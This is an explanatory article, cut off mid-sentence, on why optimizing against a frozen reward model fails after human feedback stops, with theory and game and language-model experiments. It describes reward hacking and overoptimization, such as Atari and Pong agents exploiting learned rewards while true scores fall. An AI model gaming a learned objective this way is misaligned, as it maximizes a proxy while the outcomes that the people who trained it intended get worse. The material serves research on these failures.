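# What goes wrong when optimization continues after human feedback collection has stopped

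## How a learned objective is built, and what it means to stop collecting feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system toward a goal that nobody can write down as a formula, such as writing useful summaries or funny jokes. People compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one, and a separate model learns from their choices to score any output. Developers then train the system to produce outputs that score highly. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, and many other developers of language models have since adopted some version of it.

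Developers usually collect a batch of human comparisons, fit a scoring model to it, and then train the system against that model without collecting further human judgments. As training continues, the system's behavior moves away from what people judged, and its users and their tasks may change too. A score that was a reasonable guide to what people want when the model was fitted can therefore become a poorer one.

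### The training pipeline

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats as standard the recipe that OpenAI published in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It begins with a language model that has learned to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a huge body of web text. Such a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it on examples of questions with good answers, roughly 10,000 of them in this recipe. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, produces the starting model.

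The starting model then writes two answers to each of many prompts. It picks each word at random according to its probabilities, so the two answers differ. A human labeler reads both and chooses one. Each comparison produces a record of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts at this stage.

Developers next build the reward model, which gives each response a single number. They usually copy the starting model, add a small output layer that produces the number, and train the result until chosen responses tend to score above rejected ones. The finished reward model can score any response to any prompt, including responses that no person has read. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the economic reason for using a reward model. Reinforcement learning can require hundreds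 or thousands of hours of experience, and paying people to judge all of it would cost far too much.

In the last stage, developers train the policy, which is the model itself, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response. The policy begins as a copy of the starting model. It writes responses to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The slightly altered policy then writes new responses, and the cycle repeats. No person takes part in this loop. If developers leave the reward model unchanged throughout, it is called frozen.

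### From choices to scores

A labeler supplies a choice, and the reward model must supply a number. The usual bridge between them is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the scores of two items into the probability that a judge prefers one of them. For responses A and B with scores $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

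If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. A difference of 3 raises the prediction to 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

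Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave the labeler's choice. When A scores 2 and B scores 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 1.31 if the labeler chose B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more.

This formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 predict the same 73% as scores of 2 and 1, and a developer could add any constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt without changing the predictions. A score of 2 therefore means only that people like those who did the labeling would probably prefer the response to one with a score of 1 on the same prompt, not that the response is good.

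The formula also implies that labelers almost never make mistakes when the gap in scores is large. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, since people sometimes err even when the answer is obvious. They assumed a 10% chance that a labeler answers at random, which caps the predicted preference at 95%.

### Training the policy without letting it wander

With a reward model in hand, the simplest plan would be to raise the average score as far as possible. Developers almost always add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the combined objective in this form:

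$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $D$, $y$ is a response that the policy $\pi$ generates to it, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second contains the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for the response to the starting model's, and it is measured in nats. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much each nat lowers the objective.

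Suppose the starting model would have written a certain response once in a thousand tries and the policy now writes it once in ten. The ratio is 100, and its natural logarithm is about 4.6. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the response incurs a penalty of 0.46 points, so the shift improves the objective only if the reward model scores the response high enough to offset that penalty. A smaller $\beta$ reduces the penalty and lets the policy move further from the starting model to raise its score.

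Rafailov and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, since a policy trained only to maximize the score could settle on one high-scoring answer to each prompt. The penalty does not improve the reward model. Human judgment enters the objective only through $r$, and optimization can run for any number of steps without another label.

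Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model. The policy that exactly maximizes this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Solving for the score $r$ gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so the constant cancels. The formula then expresses the labelers' choices in terms of the policy's own probabilities, and developers can fit the policy directly to the recorded pairs. Each training step makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model, and $\beta$ still controls how far the policy may depart from that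 model. In its basic form, DPO samples no new responses during training. The pairs need not come from the model being trained, and developers often reuse public datasets that contain other models' responses.

### Fixed and fresh: four regimes

A system that learns from human comparisons can keep collecting them while its policy trains. In the system that Christiano and colleagues built for Atari games and simulated robots, three processes ran at the same time: the policy acted and trained on predicted rewards, people compared clips of its behavior that were one or two seconds long, and the reward model was repeatedly refitted to all the comparisons gathered so far. People could therefore judge new behavior while the policy was still learning. The standard language-model pipeline doesn't collect this feedback during policy training. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) attributes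 this to cost, since asking people about every response is usually infeasible.

Developers can separately freeze or renew the responses the policy trains on, the human labels, and the reward model. For example, a frozen reward model can score new responses without new labels, and new labelers can judge old responses. Developers can also retrain a reward model on old comparisons, which yields a new model but no new information from people.

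Responses are on-policy data when they come from the current policy. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) applies this strictly, counting responses from the policy's starting version as off-policy once training has changed the policy. The comparisons used to train a standard reward model are therefore off-policy for nearly all of the policy training that relies on them.

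| Regime | Responses | Human labels | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline preference learning | Fixed, from the starting model or other models | Fixed | None in DPO; the policy's probabilities play its part |
| On-policy training against a frozen reward model | Fresh, from the current policy | Fixed before policy training | Fixed |
| Iterated RLHF | Fresh in every round | Fresh in every round | Retrained between rounds, fixed within each |
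| Continual-learning agent | Fresh, from use after release | May continue, arrive irregularly or stop | May be fixed, updated or absent |

Offline preference learning never evaluates the policy's new responses during training. Training against a frozen reward model does evaluate them, but that model was trained on judgments of earlier responses.

Iterated RLHF collects new human feedback between rounds of training. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a typical round. The current policy writes two answers to a new prompt, a judge picks one, the comparison joins a growing dataset, developers retrain the reward model on the whole dataset, and the policy trains against the result. The reward model is still frozen until the next labels are collected, so a long round can reproduce, on a smaller scale, the problem that the rounds are meant to solve. Lambert reports that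 by 2026 models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training, and that the makers of the most complex models have not released full details. The number of training rounds therefore doesn't show how often anyone collected new human judgments.

A continual-learning agent is one whose weights, memory or tools keep changing through its own experience after release. It may learn from user corrections or only from whether its actions succeeded. Its behavior can also change without any training step. If it saves a note that alters how it handles later requests, its effective policy has changed, and the KL penalty from its original training did not constrain that change.

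### What "online" means

Much of the literature sorts methods into "online" and "offline", but papers define these terms differently. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) calls the original form of RLHF online because it trains on samples from the current policy. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) classifies the same kind of training as offline RLHF because of how developers gather the data for the reward model. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) calls learning offline when the developer cannot go back to the source of preferences during training.

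Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no unified definition of online and offline training. They count a reward model's output as feedback from the environment, which makes standard RLHF online and DPO offline. They also note the opposing argument that a static reward model cannot keep representing the environment, so training against one is offline.

Online preference learning trains on fresh samples from the current policy, but the judge of those samples may be a person, a frozen reward model or an updated one. A claim that online training works better is hard to interpret without knowing which judge it used. The advantage might come from fresh responses, fresh human judgments, or both, and new labels helped only in the last two cases. One can't infer the judge from the algorithm's name. Lambert describes online versions of DPO that sample from the current model during training,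 and in one of them a reward model relabels the new pairs.

### Three ways an objective goes stale

A learned objective can be wrong from the start because labelers made mistakes or there were too few comparisons. It goes stale when it fits the behavior, people or tasks it came from but no longer fits the ones developers apply it to.

The cause most closely tied to training is that the policy moves away from the starting model. The reward model learned from the starting model's responses, but optimization pushes the policy toward responses that the starting model seldom wrote. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how a reward model fitted to limited feedback gives inaccurate scores to inputs that were not in its training data. Researchers call it overoptimization when the score keeps rising while the quality it should represent stalls or falls.

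People's preferences can also change while the policy does not, which is called preference drift. Suppose 73% of labelers preferred a detailed answer to a brief one, and the reward model learned a gap of one point. If users later split evenly, the correct gap is zero, but a frozen reward model still gives the detailed answer an extra point. Chaudhari and colleagues raise the related problem that the people who evaluate a model may differ from those whose choices trained the reward model. This can have the same effect on the score, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

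Finally, the tasks can change. A reward model fitted to short chat answers may have to score long programming sessions, where good work looks different. The KL penalty offers little protection here, because developers compute it on the training prompts. A policy can stay close to its starting model on those prompts and still receive unreliable scores on new ones.

Each cause requires different new data. When the policy has moved, people need to compare its current responses. When preferences have drifted, old pairs can still be informative if people judge them again. New tasks require new prompts, and often labelers who know the work well enough to tell a good result from a poor one.

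## Theory of why a fixed reward model fails as the policy moves

Suppose responses differ in a single trait, $a$, such as how much detail they give, and the true reward is $4a - a^2$. People then want more detail up to $a = 2$ and less beyond it. The starting model writes responses near $a = 1$, so labelers compare only those. Developers fit a reward model that can represent only straight lines. The true reward has a slope of $4 - 2a$, so the reward model learns a slope of about +2 near $a = 1$. Only differences between scores matter, so the line in the table is placed to match the true reward at $a = 1$.

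| $a$ | True reward | Learned reward | Slope of true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | +2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | 9 | −4 |

Optimization helps until $a = 2$, where the true reward peaks. After that, every step lowers the true reward, while the learned reward keeps rising by 2 for each unit of $a$. At $a = 3$ the policy is no better than when it started, and at $a = 4$ it is much worse. Another million comparisons from around $a = 1$ would not help, because they would only confirm the slope of +2.

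The reward model would also pass a test on the starting model's responses. If $a$ is normally distributed across those responses, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the learned and true rewards have a correlation of 0.94, and the reward model ranks 99.8% of pairs correctly. For a policy whose responses have the same spread around $a = 3$, it ranks 99.8% of pairs incorrectly.

A KL penalty limits the damage only if developers choose its strength, $\beta$, well. In this example, the policy that maximizes the learned reward minus the penalty has the same spread as the starting model and a mean of $1 + 0.5/\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the mean is at the best point, $a = 2$, and the policy is 2 nats from the starting model. With $\beta$ at 0.25, the mean is at $a = 3$, 8 nats away, and the policy has lost all the true reward it had gained. The right value of $\beta$ depends on where the true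 reward peaks, and comparisons from around $a = 1$ contain little information about that.

### Why unlimited labels may not be enough

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a general version of this argument. Let $\theta$ stand for the reward model's parameters (in the example, the slope of the line), $\pi^1$ for the starting policy and $\pi^i$ for the policy after some updates. For responses drawn from a policy $\pi$, the reward model's average penalty is

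$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l) \sim P_\pi}\big[-\log \sigma\big(R_\theta(x,y_w) - R_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the response the labeler chose, $y_l$ is the one the labeler rejected, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the Bradley-Terry formula.

The labels come from $\pi^1$. As their number grows, the fitted reward model therefore approaches $\theta^\circ$, the parameters that minimize $\mathcal{L}^{\pi^1}$. During training, however, the reward model scores responses from $\pi^i$, and the best parameters for those are $\theta^*$, which minimize $\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}$. It follows from the definition of a minimum that

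$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^\circ) \ge \mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^*)$$

Ackermann and colleagues expect the two sides to be equal only when $\pi^i = \pi^1$, which typically means at the first training step.

The error carries over to the policy. Reinforcement learning estimates a policy gradient, the direction of change that raises the average score fastest. If the scores come from $\theta^\circ$ instead of $\theta^*$, this direction is generally wrong. The gradient estimate is then inconsistent, meaning that it doesn't approach the right value however much data one collects. In the opening example, $\theta^\circ$ is +2 throughout, but the best-fitting slope $\theta^*$ at $a = 3$ is −2, so training pushes the policy in exactly the wrong direction.

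The inequality does not specify the size of the gap, which could be small. $\theta^*$ is only the best approximation of the human reward that this kind of reward model can achieve around the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues also note that correcting the reward model does not guarantee that the policy reaches the optimum.

### Misspecification and finite data

The argument assumes that no setting of the parameters reproduces the human reward, a condition called misspecification. A reward model that could also represent curves would not be misspecified here. Given enough comparisons near $a = 1$, it would learn $4a - a^2$, which is correct everywhere, so $\theta^\circ$ and $\theta^*$ would coincide.

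Statisticians use the term covariate shift when the inputs change but the rule linking inputs to answers does not. Here the inputs are pairs of responses and the answers are people's choices. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that if the model class contains the truth, ordinary fitting on the old data is the best possible method, up to a constant factor. Its excess error on the new inputs is proportional to

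$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_T\, \mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\big)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of labels, $\mathcal{I}_S$ measures how much the old inputs reveal about each parameter, and $\mathcal{I}_T$ measures how much each parameter matters for predictions on the new inputs. One of their examples is a linear regression in which the old inputs have a mean of zero and a variance of one in every dimension. With ten dimensions, moving the inputs by ten units raises the trace from 10 to 110, so it takes eleven times as many labels to keep the same error.

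Error from limited data can be large after a distribution shift. More labels from the original distribution reduce that error, but they do not remove error from misspecification, which occurs when the model class does not contain the true model. Ge and colleagues proved that in some misspecified cases, ordinary fitting converges to the wrong answer while a weighted fit converges to the right one.

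Either error can make the learned reward rise while quality falls, so the two can look alike during training. A curve-fitting reward model trained on only a few hundred noisy comparisons from a narrow range around $a = 1$ might estimate the curvature badly and send the policy past the peak.

It is unclear how misspecified large reward models are. Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are flexible enough to be approximately well specified, while Ackermann and colleagues assume that the human reward generally lies outside the model class. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) describes an earlier finding that importance weighting affects a neural network mainly early in training, and that the effect fades once the network separates the two classes of examples. This suggests that weights matter less for a network that can fit all its data.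 But a larger network cannot remove every source of misspecification, because the Bradley-Terry formula gives each response one score and so cannot represent a population that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Reweighting old comparisons

Developers could obtain $\theta^*$ by asking people to compare responses from the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues instead propose importance weighting, which reuses the old comparisons but counts some more than others. A pair that is twice as likely under the current policy as under the starting one counts twice.

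To derive the weights, write the average penalty under the current policy as a sum over all possible comparisons, where $\ell_\theta$ is the penalty for one comparison. Then multiply and divide by the probability of each comparison under the starting policy:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta) = \sum P_{\pi^i}\, \ell_\theta = \sum P_{\pi^1}\, \frac{P_{\pi^i}}{P_{\pi^1}}\, \ell_\theta$$

The right-hand side is an average over the old data, with each penalty multiplied by $w = P_{\pi^i}/P_{\pi^1}$. The probability of a comparison is the probability of the prompt, times the policy's probabilities for the two responses, times the probability that a person chooses $y_w$ over $y_l$. The prompt and the person's choice have the same probabilities in both cases, so they cancel:

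$$w(x, y_w, y_l) = \frac{\pi^i(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^1(y_w \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi^i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi^1(y_l \mid x)}$$

Developers who still have the starting model can compute these ratios without new responses or labels. The method requires the starting policy to give some probability to every response the current policy can write, which language models do because they give every sequence of words a probability above zero. The cancellation also requires the prompts and people's preferences to stay the same, so the weights correct only for changes in the policy.

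Suppose the policy in the opening example has moved to a mean of 3. A single response then has a weight of $e^{8(a-2)}$, which is 0.0003 at $a = 1$ and 55 at $a = 2.5$. The weighted fit therefore depends mostly on the few old responses with unusually high $a$, where the true reward slopes downward. Only about one old response in 740 lies above 2.5.

Ackermann and colleagues bound the error of the weighted fit, $\tilde\theta$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

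$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\tilde\theta) - \mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^*) \;\le\; 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N(\mathcal{F}) + W C \sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, $W$ is the largest possible weight and $C$ is the largest possible penalty for one comparison. The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_N(\mathcal{F})$ measures how well this class of reward models can fit noise, and for models with bounded parameters it shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. If $W$ is finite, the right-hand side therefore goes to zero and the weighted fit becomes as good as $\theta^*$. An unweighted fit has no such guarantee, because it approaches $\theta^\circ$.

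The bound gives no information when $W$ is too large. Ackermann and colleagues used 278,496 comparisons in their language-model experiments. With that many comparisons and 95% confidence, the square-root term is about $0.005\,WC$. Once $W$ passes 194, this term exceeds $C$, and no average penalty can be larger than $C$.

### Why the weights explode

A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens (words or word fragments), so small changes multiply. If each of 100 tokens is 5% more likely under the new policy, the ratio for the response is $1.05^{100}$, or about 131. A comparison contains two responses, so its weight is about 17,000 if both have changed this much. The weight passes 194 even if each token is only 2.7% more likely.

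Such weights must be rare, because the average weight over comparisons from the starting policy is exactly 1. At most one comparison in 17,000 can have a weight of 17,000, so a dataset of 33,000 comparisons would contain at most two on average, and the labels on those two could dominate the fit. A dataset with none would show no sign of a problem, although its weighted average would be badly wrong.

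Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that when the logarithm of the importance weight stays close to its average, a sample of roughly $e^{D}$ is both necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate, where $D$ is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one. A sample just past this size does not yet give high accuracy. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) restates the result for rare events and derives an error bound that shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data.

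For the policy at $a = 3$ in the opening example, the divergence is 8 nats for one response and 16 for a pair, so the theorem requires about 9 million comparisons. Language models often move much further. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) reports divergences of 27 to 69 nats in summarization models trained on human preferences. Even at 27 nats, estimating an average over single responses would take about 500 billion samples, and estimating one over pairs would take the square of that number.

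In practice, Ackermann and colleagues flatten these weights by raising each one to a small power. With their exponent of 0.001, a weight of 17,000 becomes about 1.01. Flattening stabilizes training, but the consistency proof no longer applies because the fit is now close to an unweighted one.

### Low error and high regret

A reward model's accuracy matters because it affects the policy trained on it. Theorists measure that policy by its regret, which is how far its true reward falls below that of the best policy. A small average error in the reward model does not guarantee a small regret.

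*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even when a reward model's error is known to be small over the data distribution, regret can be large once the policy moves away from that distribution. Ackermann and colleagues describe this result as close to the motivation for their own work.

Suppose the starting model writes one terrible response once in a million tries. Its true reward is −5, but the reward model gives it +5. All other responses have a true reward of 0, and the reward model scores them correctly. The mean squared error is $10^2 \times 10^{-6}$, or 0.0001, which no ordinary test would detect. If the policy is then trained to maximize the learned reward with a KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ of 0.25, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the terrible response by $e^{5/0.25}$, about 485 million, and writes it 99.8% of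 the time. With $\beta$ at 0.5, it does so about 2% of the time.

A result of this kind proves only that a failure is possible. A real training run might never sample the terrible response, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the policy samples. If the response stays as rare as it was in the starting model, a run that draws 100,000 responses has about a one-in-ten chance of producing it even once. But similar responses might share the same scoring error and be much easier to find.

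Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, asked when optimizing an imperfect reward is sure to help. They start from a proxy reward that has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward on the starting policy's behavior. They define reward hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than the starting policy's. In the opening example, further training lowers the true reward from $a = 2$, but reward hacking by this definition occurs only beyond $a = 3$.

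They prove that penalizing the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, can guarantee an improvement in the true reward. $\chi^2$ is the average squared weight under the starting policy, minus one, so rare, very large weights dominate it. For the terrible response, the KL divergence is only about 14 nats, while $\chi^2$ is about a million.

For single responses, one can derive a guarantee of this type in a few steps. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the starting policy. The proxy then equals $r$ times the true reward plus a remainder that has no correlation with the true reward and a variance of $1 - r^2$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can raise the average remainder by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Any further gain in the proxy has to come from the true reward:

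$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

In the opening example, the correlation $r$ is 0.94. If the policy moves from $a = 1$ to $a = 1.5$, $\chi^2$ is 1.7, and the formula guarantees a gain of 0.63 points on the original scale. The actual gain is 0.75. At $a = 2$, $\chi^2$ is 54 and the formula no longer guarantees any gain, even though the policy performs best there. The guarantee is therefore conservative. Using it also requires developers to estimate $r$, for which they need some measurement of the true reward.

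### What the data must cover

Song and colleagues compared DPO with "online" reinforcement learning, in which a frozen reward model scores fresh responses. Both methods use the same old human comparisons and receive no new labels, but they differ in what those comparisons must cover.

They measure coverage by the largest ratio of a policy's probability for a response to the starting policy's. Global coverage requires a single limit, $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$, on this ratio for every possible policy. Local coverage requires a limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting policy. The true objective in their analysis is the human reward minus the KL penalty, and they assume human choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with bounded rewards.

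For DPO, if the scores implied by the policy have a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ on the starting policy's responses and global coverage holds, the regret is at most a constant times $C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Without global coverage, a policy can meet the same accuracy condition and still have an infinitely bad objective value.

Their proof uses three possible responses, A, B and C, and the starting policy never writes C. Suppose it writes A and B half the time each, both have a true reward of 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. A policy that writes A and B 18.4% of the time each gives both an implied score, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, of −0.1, which is nearly right. Both scores are wrong by the same amount, so their difference is exactly right, and comparisons between A and B cannot reveal the error. But this policy writes C the remaining 63% of the time, and no labeler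 has ever seen C.

Reinforcement learning on fresh responses can detect this, because the policy would soon generate C and incur the KL penalty for it. Song and colleagues prove that if the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, the KL divergence of the resulting policy is at most $2R'/\beta$. Local coverage within that distance is then enough to keep the regret to at most a constant times $C_{\mathrm{KL}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $C_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the local limit and $\varepsilon$ is now the frozen reward model's mean squared error. Local coverage is never a stronger requirement than global coverage, so this guarantee is never worse than the one for DPO.

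The theorem's guarantee can still be very weak. With $R'$ at 5 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the permitted divergence is 100 nats. Song and colleagues point out that the probability ratio can grow exponentially with the divergence, so $C_{\mathrm{KL}}$ could be enormous. For the terrible response, the ratio is about a million and $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is 0.01. Their product is 10,000, so the theorem does not rule out the failure.

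The contrast with DPO is also less absolute for real language models. They give every response some probability, so global coverage technically holds with a very large $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$, and the loss is no longer infinite, though it may be very large. The theorem also assumes that reinforcement learning finds the exact optimum, which real training does not guarantee. Song and colleagues do not analyze methods that collect new preference labels, which they leave to future work. Li and Yan (2025) analyze that setting in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* and bound the regret when the policy keeps gathering new comparisons.

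### Objectives that leave something out

A reward model can also fail because it omits things that people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values all $L$ attributes of the world but gives an AI system an objective that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the system must eventually reduce some attributes to keep raising others.

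They illustrate this with a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, in that order, and none can fall below zero. The true utility is 16. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, all four attributes reach 5, where the true utility peaks at 20. The system's own objective is only 10 at that point, so it continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. The true utility is then 14.1, less than at the start.

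Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever a system optimizing an incomplete objective settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its minimum. Their main theorem gives conditions under which optimizing any fixed, incomplete objective eventually drives true utility below any given level, whatever optimization method the system uses. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough.

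The theorem concerns optimization that never ends, and does not estimate how soon the harm begins. Real training stops after a finite number of steps. A KL penalty also limits how far the policy moves, though it does not protect any particular attribute. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested many imperfect objectives in small simulated environments, such as grids for an agent to cross. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. They explain the drop geometrically. At first, raising the proxy reward usually raises the true reward too. When the policy reaches a limit of what the environment allows, it has to change direction to keep raising the proxy, and the new direction may reduce the true reward. Their proxies were random mixtures of reward functions, so the percentage does not predict how often reward models trained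 on human choices will fail.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider changing the objective while optimization continues, which does not help in the worst case. A system could destroy a large amount of an attribute missing from its objective, for a tiny gain in one the objective includes, before the person can react. The only safe choice is then to switch the system off immediately.

The result improves if the system is efficient, meaning that it reduces a missing attribute only to free resources for the attributes in its objective. The person should then choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the gain in utility per unit of the limited resource. For small enough changes, raising this objective always raises the true utility. In the recommender example, an attribute with value $s$ has a sensitivity of $1/(2s)$. At the start this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and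 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the incomplete objective of revenue and engagement is the right choice. Once all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, and raising the same objective further does harm.

Improvement is therefore guaranteed as long as the person updates the objective before the system leaves the region where the objective is valid. Between updates, the system can travel at most its speed multiplied by the elapsed time, so faster optimization requires more frequent updates. If the system can also hold constant every attribute the objective doesn't mention, repeated updates lead to the best possible state.

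These guarantees depend on a person who sees the whole state of the world at each update and knows exactly how much each attribute matters in that state. In RLHF, developers have to infer this from a limited number of noisy comparisons, and labelers may overlook the attribute that is declining. The theoretical model also doesn't account for the resources an update takes.

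## Experiments in which the true objective is known

Theory shows that a frozen reward model can fail, but not how often or how soon this happens in practice. To measure that, researchers need a task whose true objective they know, so that they can hide it during training and then use it to grade the result. Video games work well because they keep score. Language tasks have no built-in score, so researchers substitute a large reward model for the human and treat its scores as the true objective.

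### Freezing the feedback in games

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested a version of their system in which they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, when the policy was still untrained, rather than throughout. A program provided synthetic labels by choosing whichever clip earned more reward in the underlying task. In simulated robotics tasks, such as making a robot run to the right, they used 700 labels per run and averaged five runs. In Atari games they used about 5,500 labels and averaged three runs.

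The policies whose reward models were trained only on early labels performed poorly. Christiano and colleagues explain that a policy reaches new situations as it improves, so a reward model fitted to its early behavior captures only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. An untrained player probably loses many more points than it wins, so its clips would contain few examples of scoring.

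Both versions of the system received about the same number of labels, so the difference came from which behavior the labels covered. But the test is harsher than ordinary RLHF for language models, because these agents could do almost nothing when labeling began, while a language model can already write passable answers at that stage.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues froze the reward model much later. Their agents began by imitating an expert's play in nine Atari games, then trained for 50 million steps on rewards learned from up to 6,800 comparisons. Those comparisons covered less than 1% of the agents' experience. For each game, the researchers then froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

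The new agents did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, even though their reward model was fully trained from the first step. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse, and the predicted reward rose while the game score fell sharply.

Because the true score was known, Ibarz and colleagues could investigate whether a low score arose because the reward model had not fitted its labels or because the agent had failed to maximize the learned reward. They compared learned and true rewards over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. With synthetic labels, the two agreed reasonably well in most games, though less closely over the shorter stretches. They concluded that agents could exploit imprecise timing in the learned reward, for example by repeating the moment just before a real reward.

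Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen. When labels kept arriving, an annotator could mark an exploit as bad once the agent used it often. Reward hacking still occurred at times, especially when the labels were noisy. The score then dropped while the predicted reward rose, but these drops were temporary.

The experiment does not show what would have happened if the original agents had kept training after their last label. A new agent takes its own path through the game and can find exploits that the original agent never tried, so nobody had labeled them. Most of the labels were also synthetic. Human labelers made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons, and some labelers taught a different goal. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. Both game studies used small networks that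 learned from screen images or simulated joints, so they are now useful mainly as early demonstrations of the problem.

### A reward model in place of the human

Measuring overoptimization with human labelers is expensive because the effects are small and tracing a curve requires many measurements, each with many labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the labelers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT.

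The policy, usually a model with 1.2 billion parameters, generated pairs of responses, and the gold model labeled the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues produced 100,000 comparisons and held back 10% for testing. They trained proxy reward models smaller than the gold model, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized against a frozen proxy and used the gold model only to grade the results. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of one.

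They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty in most experiments. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights alone: the policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt, and the one with the highest proxy score becomes the answer. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the starting policy depends only on $n$:

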